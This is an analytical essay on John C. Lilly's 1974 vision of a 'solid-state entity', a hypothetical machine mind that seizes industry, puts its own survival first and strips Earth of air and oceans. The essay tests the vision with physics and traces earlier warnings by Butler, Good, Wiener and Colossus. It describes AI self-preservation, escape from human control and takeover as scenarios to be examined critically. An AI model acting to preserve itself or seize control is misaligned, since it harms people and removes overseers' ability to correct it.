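Without the comet, the broadcasts and the whales, the forecast comes down to six premises and a conclusion.

1. People will build machines that can program themselves.
2. People will let these machines run society, including the mines and factories that make more machines.
3. The machines will join into one mind that people cannot control.
4. That mind will put its own survival above theirs.
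5. Electronics and organic life need incompatible surroundings.
6. The mind will be able to change the surroundings of the whole planet.

It will therefore make the Earth fit for electronics, and organic life will end.

Machines that write and correct programs now exist, as the message assumed, although they arrived later than it said. The handover is also plausible, because each step offers an immediate benefit and the harm comes later. But people would have to give up control of every stage of production, from mining to the finished machine, because keeping even one essential stage, such as purifying the silicon, would let them stop the machines from multiplying.

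The step from a network to a single mind is less well supported. Telephones connected people all over the world without giving them one purpose, and a computer network can carry traffic between programs with opposite aims. Rival machine minds might be no safer for people than a single one, but to remove the air, they would have to agree, or one would have to defeat the rest.

Lilly does not explain why the entity wants to survive. Animals want to survive because those that did not left fewer descendants, but a computer has no such ancestry. People could deliberately give a computer the desire to survive. A machine with some other aim might also try to keep running because it could not achieve that aim otherwise. Later writers on AI developed this point in detail.

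The ending has a bigger gap. By the twenty-third century the entity has its vacuum and people live under strengthened domes with their own air, so the domes have resolved whatever incompatibility there was between people and machines. The entity supports the cities for centuries, at first "in deference to Man", and then destroys them for no stated reason. The human extinction Lilly warned about therefore does not follow from the premise about surroundings. It needs another premise, perhaps that the entity stops caring about people and wants the energy it uses to support them.

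### Electronics in air and water

In Lilly's message, the machines use cooling water, which only has to be clean. He had good reasons to think water should be kept away from computers, since damp air corrodes metal contacts, a splash can short a circuit, and the computer rooms of his day had filtered, dry air. But water carries heat away far better than air does, and a pipe keeps it off the circuits. IBM was already using chilled water to cool some of its largest computers in the 1960s.

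In 2018 Microsoft filled a steel cylinder with 864 servers and dry nitrogen and sank it off the Orkney Islands in Scotland. When engineers raised it two years later, the servers had failed at about one-eighth the rate of a matching group on land. So Lilly was probably right that electronics do better without oxygen and moisture. But a steel cylinder was enough to keep both out, and the cold sea carried away the heat.

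Lilly's claim that no such computer could exist in salty, humid air was wrong when he made it. The US Navy, which had helped fund his dolphin research, had been taking computers to sea since the early 1960s.

Self-replicating machines would also have a use for water, since a large chip factory can use millions of litres of purified water a day to rinse silicon wafers. In the message, the entity adapts its factories to work in a vacuum. That might be possible, but it would have to clean the wafers with something other than water, which is cheap and plentiful.

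A vacuum would also make machines harder to cool. With no air or water to carry heat away, a machine can only radiate it or conduct it into the ground. At 60°C, a square metre of radiator gives off about 700 watts, less than a single large AI chip of the mid-2020s uses. The atmosphere also blocks most cosmic rays, with about ten tonnes of air above every square metre of ground, and without it many more energetic particles would reach the surface. Lilly was partly right that solid-state minds would withstand radiation better than people, because an ordinary chip can typically survive at least ten times the dose that would kill a person. But a single energetic particle can change a stored 1 to a 0.

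Lilly's central premise fails as he stated it, because electronics need clean, dry surroundings only within a few millimetres of the circuits, and a casing can provide them. A stronger premise would be that machines and people might compete for the same land, energy and water. That competition could still harm people, but it would give the entity no reason to remove the oceans.

### What it would take to strip the Earth

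If the entity wanted a vacuum anyway, it would have to lift the air and water out of the Earth's gravity. Gravity weakens with distance in such a way that the energy needed to carry a kilogram away for good is the strength of gravity at the surface multiplied by the Earth's radius:

9.82 × 6,371,000 ≈ 63 million joules per kilogram.

Burning about 1.4 kilograms of petrol releases that much. The atmosphere has a mass of about 5.15 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, and the oceans about 1.4 × 10²¹. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 5.5 × 10²⁴ joules a year. The table compares several tasks on the generous assumption that the entity could use all of that energy.

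| Task | Energy (joules) | Time using all sunlight reaching Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a billion tonnes of machinery off the Earth | 6.3 × 10¹⁹ | 6 minutes |
| Lift off the atmosphere | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 59 years |
| Evaporate the oceans | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 640 years |
| Lift off the oceans | 8.8 × 10²⁸ | 16,000 years |
| Free the Earth from the Sun's gravity | 2.6 × 10³³ | 480 million years |

In the message, the entity has decided by the twenty-third century to remove the air, and by the twenty-fifth it has moved on to steering the planet. That leaves about 200 years, or 300 at most, for the removal. Removing the atmosphere in 200 years would take about 30 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth over that period. Removing the oceans in the same time would take 80 times all of that sunlight.

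Lilly was right that the oceans would start to evaporate once the air pressure was gone. But evaporation cools the water that remains, so the oceans would freeze over unless the entity kept heating them. Even with all the sunlight, just turning them to vapour would take more than twice the time available.

The entity could instead get its power from the oceans. About one in every 6,400 of their hydrogen atoms is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that releases energy when its nuclei fuse. The deuterium in a kilogram of seawater could in principle yield about 12 billion joules, nearly 200 times the energy needed to lift that kilogram into space. The oceans therefore hold enough fuel for their own removal, though nobody knows how to fuse it on anything like that scale. Heat would then be the obstacle. If a tenth of the power leaked into the ground, the surface would have to reach roughly 200°C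 to radiate it away, and that temperature would harm computers much more than damp air would.

Lilly writes that the entity removes the atmosphere by means people do not understand. Even an unknown method would need at least this much energy, unless energy can come from nothing. The same applies to the voyage through the galaxy. All the deuterium in the oceans would provide less than one per cent of the energy needed to free the Earth from the Sun. To get enough, the entity would have to collect the Sun's entire output for about 80 days.

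Moving the machines off the Earth would be far easier than removing the air. Lifting a billion tonnes of them into space would take as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in six minutes, or in ten hours if the rockets wasted 99 per cent of it. An entity that disliked air and water could settle on the Moon, which has almost none of either. It could do so centuries before it was able to strip them from the Earth, so stripping the Earth would be unnecessary.

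### Machines that share human needs

Lilly's first answer, on page 151, was that people should study their own evolution and that of other large-brained mammals instead of encouraging a new solid-state form of life.

If people did build computers capable of independent thought, Lilly wanted the machines to "identify with Man's own survival", and he thought this required a structure similar to the human one. Otherwise people and the machines would not share the same survival needs. In the message, the entity keeps people away because it expects them to try to change it in this way. This implies, though Lilly does not say so, that people would have to make the change at the start, while the machine still could not stop them.

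Lilly's phrase covers both a machine that cares whether people survive and one that simply needs the same things they do. He relied mainly on shared needs, which are a weak protection. A thinking machine that depended on air and fresh water would have a reason to preserve them, but it might also want them all for itself. Human beings share the same structure and needs and still kill one another, as Lilly had just been trying to explain. A machine that cared about people would be much safer, even if it ran on silicon and needed neither air nor water.

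He also suggested using genetic engineering to create new kinds of brain, similar enough to human ones for the two to survive together. If people were going to become the servants of more intelligent beings, he reasoned, they should at least create beings that would help them develop. Later in the book, one of the Three Beings lists five ways humanity could destroy life on Earth: nuclear weapons, chemical and biological agents, artificial organisms, violent belief systems and human arrogance. The engineered brains Lilly proposed closely resemble the artificial organisms on this list. The list doesn't include computers, although the Beings discuss them shortly afterwards.

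The most practical proposals come from that later conversation, on page 198. The Third Being reports that many people want computers programmed only for the survival of all the Earth's organisms, humans included, and want a ban on using computers as weapons. Lilly does not explain how a programmer would write such an instruction, and the goal is difficult to state because many organisms survive by eating others.

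### What ECCO wanted

Lilly once called ECCO "one of God's field offices", according to Kook Science's *Earth Coincidence Control Office (ECCO)*. The blog post *Communication from E.C.C.O. (maybe)* (2014) reproduces his outline, in which a Cosmic Control Center has a galactic substation called Galactic Coincidence Control. Under that is a Solar System Control Unit, which contains ECCO. Lilly thought ECCO explained chains of events that turn out so well that some intelligence seems to have planned them.

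*The Dyadic Cyclone* gives readers rules for working for ECCO. They must "know/assume/simulate" that it exists, so a person who only pretends to believe can join. They must use their best intelligence, expect the unexpected at every minute, and stay conscious and reasoning through events that may seem catastrophic. ECCO arranges long-term coincidences and leaves the short-term ones to them. Their training is lifelong, and they cannot leave. The last rule is a motto from higher up, which says that cosmic love is "absolutely Ruthless and Highly Indifferent" and teaches its lessons whether people like them or not.

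Under these rules, no event can count as evidence against ECCO, because a lucky escape is taken as ECCO protecting its agent and a disaster as ECCO teaching him. Lilly applied both readings to himself. He credited coincidence control with his rescue from the pool and later told *Omni* that ECCO had thrown the bicycle accident at him.

Later accounts often make ECCO the good side in a war against evil machines. AUSPEX, a website about unidentified objects in the sky, describes a malevolent "Solid State Intelligence" as the counterpart of a benevolent ECCO. *The Scientist* provides some basis for this. The Beings work hard to keep Lilly alive, and at their last conference they ask whether they should alter the long-term coincidences so that water-based life can survive. They finally recommend giving humanity at least a few more years.

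But Lilly's ECCO is indifferent to individual agents. In *The Scientist*, the First Being says that the beings will keep using an agent as long as he is useful, that this may eventually kill him, and that the levels above care only about the combined effect of many agents. Lilly told *Omni* that the controllers were "not cruel" but "in a state of high indifference".

ECCO is also closer to a judge of the machines than to an opponent at war with them. On page 198 the First Being reports that solid-state life has already drawn hundreds of thousands of people into its mission to take over the Earth. The higher levels have not yet decided whether to allow it. The opponents in Lilly's story are the water-based civilisations and the whales that relay their messages, and the popular version seems to have merged them with ECCO.

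Lilly had enjoyed *Tron*, a 1982 film in which a master program takes over a computer and turns against its users. In the *Omni* interview, he said that a person could be thought of as a terminal run by a "cosmic computer" in ECCO, the control office. His choice of a computer to describe the beings who had been teaching him suggests that he did not fear all thinking machines.

The change of name may have encouraged the simpler version. In *The Scientist*, Lilly uses "solid-state intelligence" for the general kind of mind and "solid-state entity", or SSE, mostly for the one that takes over the Earth, though he also writes of SSEs elsewhere in the galaxy. The older name was still in use when a stranger telephoned Lilly during his *Omni* interview, published in January 1983, to ask about "the solid-state entities". It is unclear who first shortened "solid-state intelligence" to SSI. Molly Hankins's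 *John C. Lilly: Solid-State Intelligence Rebel* (2026) capitalizes the full phrase, as AUSPEX does. The capitals make it read like the name of one enemy that already exists, but people have yet to build the entity in Lilly's message.

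## How Lilly acted on the warning, and four explanations of it

When Lilly first dictated the machine message, he thought of it as a teaching story. Within months he was treating it as a report of real events, and he flew across the country to warn the President. The chapters of *The Scientist* are out of chronological order, but outside events fix enough dates to put the episodes in a likely order.

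| Probable date | Episode | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1973 or later | Lilly sees Elliot Richardson on television and decides that machines control him | In the same three weeks he saw *Executive Action*, which opened in November 1973 |
| 15 January 1974 | The comet flight | An airliner burned at Los Angeles early the next morning |
| Early 1974 | The machine message | Lilly felt that comet Kohoutek was still transmitting, and it soon faded from view |
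| After 9 August 1974 | The trip east, the White House call and the New York hospital | Gerald Ford had become president |
| Before the end of 1974 | The bicycle accident | Lilly gave the year to *Omni* |

The bicycle accident happened about a year after Craig Enright's first injection, so Lilly must have started taking ketamine in the second half of 1973. The Richardson date is the least certain.

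### The comet and the airport

On the flight to Los Angeles, Lilly believed that the comet had threatened to switch off the airport's electronics. Shortly afterwards, the pilot reported such a failure. The next morning, Lilly heard about the TWA crash. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1974) confirms the date of the crash, and the Aviation Safety Network gives the time as 1.35 a.m. and lists 63 people aboard.

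The crash had an ordinary cause. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of a Boeing 707-131B in Los Angeles*, the crew were making a visual approach over the sea at night when they ran into low cloud and fog, and they continued the approach after losing sight of the runway. Fire then spread from the nose wheel well and destroyed the cabin. The summary does not list failed landing aids among the causes.

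Lilly's own diversion to Burbank is harder to check. The Los Angeles Times' *LAX Back to Normal After Closure Caused by Fog* (1991) reports that fog sent 30 planes away from Los Angeles in about an hour that year, some of them to Burbank. Fog does not fit the evening of 15 January very well, however, because the fog that caught the TWA crew was much thicker than forecasters had predicted. That would be odd if fog had already closed the airport a few hours earlier. A power failure would better match the pilot's words as Lilly gives them. If every landing aid at such a busy airport did fail, there should be a record of it in the newspapers and the aviation authority's logs.

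Lilly's memory of the flight was not exact. In his account, the pilot pointed out the comet in the south-east. Kohoutek rose there before dawn in late 1973, but by mid-January it had passed the Sun and appeared in the south-west after sunset. He may have confused the direction or merged two flights into one. Toni seems to have been travelling with him, and thirty seconds was long enough to tell her what the comet was about to do, but Lilly gives no sign that he did.

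### The man on television

Lilly needed even less evidence to decide that machines controlled Elliot Richardson. He thought Richardson was speaking on television to convince the public that he was not an extraterrestrial agent. By that reasoning, a more ordinary speech would only be a better disguise.

Richardson was an unlikely puppet because he had resigned as attorney general rather than carry out President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal.

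Williams writes that the electricity then cut out. In Lilly's own account only the channel went blank, and it came back after a minute. Television stations sometimes lost their signal, and Lilly describes nothing that would distinguish this from an ordinary fault.

### "Atomic energy and computers"

Some time after Ford took office, Lilly decided that the government had to know about the machines. He had been taking injections almost hourly for three weeks. He told Toni he had to go east but not why, because he felt he could share his mission only with people in power. She tried to talk him out of it.

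He took a room near Central Park in New York, where old friends who were doctors prescribed him more ketamine for migraine, which by his own account he no longer had. Then he felt strong messages calling him back to Dartmouth, his first medical school, in Hanover, New Hampshire. He flew to a nearby airport, arrived late at night, injected himself in the men's room and collapsed as he came out.

An emergency squad took him to the Mary Hitchcock Hospital, where a young psychiatrist called Michael recognised him. Michael had taken ketamine himself and given it to other people. He and his chief agreed that he would escort Lilly back to New York, where they shared a hotel suite and Michael watched while Lilly went on injecting.

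Lilly rang the White House from the suite and asked for the President. Someone with what Lilly describes as a commanding voice asked what the call was about. Lilly answered that it was about "a danger to the human race involving atomic energy and computers". The person asked for more details and for his name. Lilly gave his name and went on pleading until Michael interrupted, said something into the telephone and hung up.

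The machine message does not mention atomic energy, and Lilly does not explain why he put it first. He may have judged that an official in 1974 would take a nuclear danger more seriously than one from computers. Or he may have been combining two worries, since nuclear weapons come first in the list of dangers that one of the Beings gives later in the book. Lilly did not tell the official about a planetary mind or the loss of the air and oceans.

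Michael is the only witness Lilly names. President Ford's daily diary lists calls he took, so the absence of this call would prove little.

### The New York hospital

Michael then told Lilly that his chief had foreseen something like this and had instructed him to arrange for a psychiatric hospital. Lilly refused to sign himself in and said that Michael would be his enemy if he went through with it. Michael had no licence to practise in New York, so he had found two local doctors to sign the papers and a third to take charge of Lilly. Michael also threatened to call the police. Lilly gave in, and the two doctors drove him to the hospital.

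The staff took away his clothes and his ketamine by force. Lilly thought of *Psychiatric Justice*, a book by Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who opposed holding people against their will. The head of the hospital told him they could legally keep him for only five days. Lilly called the state's mental health commission from a pay phone in the recreation room and spoke to its lawyer. He also called Toni in California.

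The doctor in charge of his case said that Lilly used ketamine because he was depressed, and that he must stay until he agreed to take an antidepressant. Lilly replied that he could not be less depressed. The offer reminded him of his old work with electrodes, and he saw it as another way to control people whose behavior others found unpleasant. He wondered how many of these drugs the doctor had tried on himself.

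Over the next three days, other staff interviewed and tested Lilly and, he writes, found no mental illness. Their finding counts against a lasting psychosis, but the ketamine had worn off completely by then, so the finding is weak evidence about his state of mind when he called the White House.

The commission could have arranged a hearing after five days, but that would have left a legal record. Lilly agreed instead to move to a second hospital, whose head interviewed him and released him over the first doctor's objections. Toni, who had come to New York to help with the negotiations, took him home, and he started using ketamine again.

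### Contact, simulation or story

Lilly never settled on one account of where the message came from. In *The Scientist*, the Third Being reports that Lilly alternates between believing in the Beings and thinking he meets them only because he has assumed they exist. Shortly afterwards Lilly asks, in the first person, whether his belief in such beings comes from his body's wish to survive death.

The case for real contact starts with the idea of a leaky mind. If information can reach a brain by routes that science has not found, then a drug that cuts a person off from his senses might help him notice it. Lilly told Michael that ketamine lowered his threshold for extraterrestrial influence. On this view, he received the evidence through his drug use, so the drug use alone would not be a reason to reject the evidence.

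The message would be evidence of contact only if it contained something Lilly could not have known or guessed, such as the position of an undiscovered comet, and if he wrote it down before anyone could check it. Instead, the message gets the Earth's composition wrong and starts from an idea Lilly had written about in 1972.

This makes simulation more likely. In the 1960s Lilly had ordered himself to believe that other beings controlled humanity, taken LSD, and experienced meeting them. By 1974 he already had most of the elements of the machine story, including computers that could revise their own programs and a network of minds across the galaxy.

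A teaching story could come from either source, since any mind can invent a story to make a point. Reading the warning this way also lets people accept Lilly's advice that computers should protect human survival without believing in a planetary machine. But Lilly did not see it as a teaching story when he was in New York, since he telephoned the White House about it.

In later statements Lilly leaned towards contact, though he said less about machines. In 1983 he told *Omni* that the staff of ECCO were "the guys who run the earth" and that he had questioned them under ketamine. He had also come to believe that a soul "essence" inhabits the body and can leave it. But he was still unsure about some of his visions. In a coma after the bicycle accident, he had seen catastrophes on other planets, and he could not decide whether they were real or "just a projection of the damage to my body".

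By then he used "solid-state consciousness" to mean a low state that a person could enter, like "rock consciousness". He remarked that nobody would ever hear from people who got stuck there. He did not repeat his claim that solid-state civilisations were controlling governments. When the interviewer asked how anyone could verify his private experiments, he replied that neither subjectivity nor objectivity exists in nature. By rejecting that distinction, he left himself no way to tell meeting a being from imagining one.

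In his 1996 introduction to *The Scientist*, Lilly advertised a compact disc called *ECCO* and listed several websites, including one about himself, but did not mention the solid-state entity. Two years later, he dismissed the machine plot in a conversation with Karl Jansen. He seems to have stopped worrying about the plot while keeping his interest in ECCO, though the evidence is only a few remarks spread over fifteen years.

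### A drug-induced delusion

The best evidence for a medical explanation is the timing. Lilly saw hidden meanings on television and called the White House during his heaviest ketamine use. After several days in hospital without ketamine, he was negotiating sensibly with doctors and a lawyer.

Ketamine has also produced similar ideas in healthy volunteers, who took far less than Lilly did. In 1983 he defined psychosis as "an insistence on staying in altered states, in spite of everyone else". This is close to what Michael had accused him of in the hotel suite.

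A diary recording each ketamine dose and how strongly Lilly believed in the machines that day would test this explanation well. If his belief stayed just as strong during weeks without the drug, ketamine would explain less of it.

The drug explains his certainty and urgency well, but not why he feared computers in particular. It also made it hard for him to follow his own rule from the 1960s not to trust a feeling of certainty.

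### A rejected part of himself

A psychological explanation appeared in July 1997 on the Extropians mailing list, an online forum for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. One member had recommended Lilly's vision to the others. In *Re Carbon-based evolution as a metaphor*, Hara Ra (1997) replied that Lilly had a dismal childhood, and that people can experience the parts of themselves they despise as outside agents, which psychologists call projection. Hara Ra added that drugs such as LSD and ketamine amplify projection.

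Lilly's own words strengthen Hara Ra's brief argument. Lilly told *Omni* that his childhood was traumatic, and the interviewer reminded him that he had once described part of himself as a "stainless-steel computer". The entity in the message could be that part grown to the size of a planet. It thinks well, cares only about its own survival and keeps people at a distance. Lilly was then withdrawing from his wife and friends to spend his time in a tank. After his LSD sessions, he had himself explained the beings he met in them as projections.

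Notes from his psychoanalysis with Robert Waelder would be useful here if they showed that he was already ashamed of a cold, mechanical side of himself. His published work suggests the opposite. He recommended that everyone think of the brain as a computer, which he would be unlikely to do if he despised that image.

Projection is also too easy to apply. An analyst can interpret a hostile being as a rejected part of the self and a kind one as a wished-for part, so projection can explain almost any vision.

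### Cold War fears of mind control

Williams places the message in the history of Cold War ideas about brainwashing. He draws on the historian Richard Hofstadter, who called the belief that a huge, hidden machinery of influence controls public life the "paranoid style". He also cites the literary scholar Timothy Melley, who argues that American conspiracy stories after the Second World War turned from small groups of plotters to large organisations, technologies and systems. Lilly's entity fits this pattern, since it grows out of telephone lines, satellites and computers without anyone plotting to create it.

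Lilly had helped create the fears that Williams describes, and he had written the paper on "modified human agents". Williams points out that the Beings in *The Scientist* speak of "agents" and "missions", as an intelligence service would. When a psychiatrist offered Lilly an antidepressant, he immediately thought of brain electrodes. Williams suggests that the story of the machines gave Lilly a way to think about a struggle over human minds in which his own research had played a part.

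This explains the content of the vision better than ketamine does. Marcia Moore, who had a very different past, took the same drug and met a loving goddess. But a comparison of two people is weak evidence, and many Americans feared brainwashing without having visions like Lilly's. His past also doesn't explain why the vision came about sixteen years after he left NIMH. Letters or tapes from 1974 in which Lilly connected the machines with his work for the intelligence services would make this explanation much stronger.

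The medical, psychological and historical explanations are compatible. Ketamine could explain why Lilly had the vision when he did and why he was certain of it, while his character and earlier work supplied its content. All three explanations also fit his own idea of a simulation. None of them strictly rules out contact, but together they account for the whole message without it.

### Whether the source matters

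Hara Ra also thought that people should embrace the developing machine entity, as a partner or as an extension of their future selves. That is a separate claim, because such an entity could be dangerous even if Lilly's dread came entirely from his childhood.

An idea can come from a very unreliable source and still be true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing by the fire, when he pictured a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because it explains how benzene behaves, and they would accept it even if he had made up the story.

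The source of a claim does matter when it is the only reason to believe the claim. Lilly's experience is the only reason to think that the comet threatened an airport, or that distant machines spoke through Richardson. Once ketamine and his expectations explain that experience, there is no reason left to believe either claim.

The forecast is different because people can check its steps without trusting Lilly, whatever his state of mind was in 1974. They can ask whether societies will hand their factories to machines that program themselves, and whether such machines would put their own survival first.

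Proof of contact would not settle those questions either, because under Lilly's theory a message could come from another civilisation and still be a lie. He believed that some of the galaxy's broadcasts were propaganda designed to make people depend on machines.

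## Earlier warnings about machines, and who read Lilly's

When *The Scientist* came out in 1978, people had been arguing in print for 115 years that machines would displace humanity. Most of the steps in Lilly's forecast had already been published, and he had certainly read at least one of the books that contained them. The motive at the end may be his own: the machines strip away the air and the oceans because these damage electronics.

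### Machines that replace their makers

On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Its writer was Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. The letter applied the theory in Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machines. Butler described them as a new kingdom of life that had grown from the lever to the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship in the world. In his account, people took the place of natural selection by keeping the machines that served them best. His example of a vestigial organ was the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe. The knob had once been broad and flat, so that a smoker could rest the hot bowl on a table.

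Butler concluded that people were creating their own successors, above all by giving machines the power to regulate themselves. He thought humans would become to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. Machines already helped to make other machines, but he thought it would be a very long time before they could reproduce without human help.

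Lilly's entity becomes dangerous when this reassurance fails. It gets the mines, the parts factories and the assembly plants, and can then multiply without people. Butler addressed a question Lilly neglected, how machines could come to have traits that help them survive. His answer was that people copy the useful machines and scrap the rest. But this selection favours machines that please their owners, so it doesn't explain why a machine would turn on its owners.

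Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine immediately. He wrote that if anyone called this impossible, their objection proved that human servitude had already begun. The letter is at least half a joke, but the point about impossibility is serious. A society that would starve without its machines can no longer switch them off, whether or not the machines can think.

Butler expanded the letter in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has destroyed its advanced machines for this reason. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of such ideas, counts at least three writers in the twenty years after 1860 who wrote at length about machines that reproduce and evolve, and what such machines might mean for humanity.

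The mathematician Alan Turing applied the idea to computers. In a 1951 talk quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. He mentioned *Erewhon* when he said this.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, reasoned in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could set a good enough machine to work designing a better one. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought the outcome might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

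Three years later, Good (1962) suggested in *The Scientist Speculates* that the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which cannot play draughts. He suggested that a machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with the potential of the baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

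The best-known version is Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reprints the passage, in which Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He added that writers seldom made this point outside science fiction, which he thought was sometimes worth taking seriously.

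Lilly and Good both expected machines that could revise themselves, but Good begins by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, while Lilly wanted people to stop developing one. Their timetables also differ. Lilly's machines take about a century to confine people to domed cities and another three or four centuries to eliminate them, and he doesn't mention each improvement making the next one quicker. Good expected an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind without such a wait.

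### Losing control without a rebellion

In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, lectured in Chicago on developments in automation since his first book on the subject. He began by attacking the common, reassuring belief that only what people put into a machine can come out of it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) blamed this belief for why people had "pooh-poohed" the danger and dismissed Butler.

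His counterexample was a program that played draughts (checkers). It gave numerical weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and chose the move with the highest total. From time to time it stopped playing to review past games and work out which weights would best have separated the wins from the losses. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen the factors but could not predict the play.

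Wiener thought that people could probably understand any machine they built sooner or later, but they might understand it too late, after it had finished its task. He compared this to a driver who reacts so slowly that the car has already hit the wall. Being able to intervene doesn't help people who don't know they need to. As machines took over more of the programming, their designers would also lose track of the steps by which the machines reached their conclusions.

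This closely resembles the middle of Lilly's message, in which programmers write better and better debugging programs until the machines can correct themselves and nobody can follow what happens inside them. In both accounts, people lose control through competent engineering, and the machines don't need to be hostile for this to happen.

Wiener thought the harm would come from a badly chosen purpose. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine trained on war games to decide when to push the nuclear button. If the scoring did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country was destroyed. He took his moral from stories about magic, such as the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom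 carries water until he nearly drowns. He wrote that people had better be sure the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it".

By this standard, Lilly's proposal to program computers for the survival of all organisms looks risky. A machine that took the instruction literally could satisfy it by sealing people in domes and supplying air and food. Lilly's entity keeps people alive this way for centuries before it stops.

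Wiener also saw a contradiction in wanting intelligent servants. A slave's owner wants the slave to be both clever and perfectly obedient, but Wiener thought complete intelligence and complete obedience were incompatible. He suspected that many Greek philosophers enslaved in Rome had ended up running their masters' lives. Lilly's computers also begin as servants, but he never asks whether obedience and intelligence conflict.

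### Two computers become one

Unlike these three essays, D. F. Jones's 1966 British novel *Colossus* centres on separate machines joining into a single mind. Its story is about a computer that controls the West's defences. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Jones, D F* mentions a claim that Jones served as a commander in the Royal Navy throughout the Second World War. EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy* places the story in the late twenty-second century, but the film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, moved it to the present. The film reached most American cinemas in 1970.

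In the film, the scientist Charles Forbin hands American nuclear defence to Colossus, a computer in caverns under the Rocky Mountains, which soon detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian. Hachette Australia's *Colossus*, a summary of the novel, emphasises that the computer asks to communicate with the other one, though Forbin had not built it to ask for things. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project*, the two governments then cut the link and the computers respond with nuclear missiles. Only the Soviet missile is stopped in time. The governments hurriedly restore the link, and by the end of the film the two machines are a single entity that rules the world.

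RetroZap's *Colossus* quotes the entity's broadcast to its new subjects: "The object in constructing me was to prevent war." Colossus also promises to end famine and disease, and wants Forbin to build bigger computers. It does what its makers asked for, but by a method they would never have accepted. The film combines Wiener's warning about giving a machine the wrong purpose with Lilly's idea of a single machine mind.

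The film *Colossus* may also explain why Lilly told the White House in 1974 that he was calling about "atomic energy and computers", since those words closely describe its plot. He was at Esalen or in Chile when the film was new, but he could have seen it later. He could also have connected the two dangers without the film, because a defence computer was an obvious worry during the Cold War.

### What was left for Lilly to add

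| Work | What people hand over | How they lose control | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Their working lives, to tending machines | They come to depend on the machines | The machines keep them like domestic animals |
| Wiener, 1960 | Factories and perhaps nuclear weapons | The machines act before people understand them | Disaster, if the purpose was wrong |
| Good, 1959–66 | Science and technology | Machines design better machines | Utopia or extermination |
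| *Colossus*, 1966 and 1970 | Nuclear defence | Two computers join and threaten to fire | One computer rules them |
| Lilly, 1978 | Industry and the upkeep of the machines | The machines link up, then correct and build themselves | Domed cities, then extinction |

Lilly's domed cities also had a precedent in E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people live underground in separate rooms and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food and conversation. They have forgotten how to repair it, and most believe the surface would kill them. They die because the Machine breaks down, whereas the people in Lilly's account die because their machine works.

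The conflict over surroundings is original to Lilly. Butler's machines need people, Wiener's have no wishes of their own, and Colossus wants obedience. In Lilly's message, the air and water that keep people alive are a problem for the machines, so the machines would have a reason to remove both even if everyone obeyed them perfectly. This idea is also the weakest part of his forecast as an account of what electronics need.

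Lilly's other contribution was to combine earlier ideas into one story in which each step leads to the next. Butler had written about human dependence on machines, Wiener about machines too fast to supervise, Good about machines designing machines, and Jones about machines merging. Lilly's story begins with machines doing arithmetic and ends about six hundred years later with an empty planet.

### What Lilly had read

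Lilly names no earlier writer on the pages where he reports and interprets the message. But the message mentions "a few men" of the mid-twentieth century who conceived of computers far more intelligent than people, and of computers that could program themselves, so he knew that others had already had these ideas.

The book Lilly most clearly read is *Star Maker* (1937), a novel by the British philosopher Olaf Stapledon. Lilly summarised it in the preface he wrote in February 1972, about two years before the message. In his summary, the consciousnesses of whole planets join to form the consciousness of a solar system and then of a galaxy. The mind of the universe finally faces its creator, who knows its faults and will tear it down to make a better one.

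The mind of Stapledon's narrator leaves his body one night and travels among the stars, joined by minds he meets on other worlds. Some civilisations in the novel push whole planets out of their orbits and steer them across the galaxy, with artificial suns for light. Lilly's entity also moves the Earth out of its orbit, does without sunlight and looks for others of its kind, and this part of the message looks most like borrowing. The novel also has intelligent sea creatures who live in telepathic partnership with spider-like toolmakers on land. Lilly's whales, which relay messages from the galaxy to receptive humans, have a similar role.

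Stapledon influenced more than Lilly's message about machines. *The Scientist* opens with a "Starmaker" creating the universe. On 150 milligrams of ketamine, Lilly felt himself part of a "We" that made one universe after another, as Stapledon's creator does.

But the planetary minds in Stapledon's *Star Maker* are made of living people in telepathic contact, and he treats them as a great achievement. Lilly's is made of computers. Even if he took the outline of his story from *Star Maker*, his fear of such a mind came from somewhere else.

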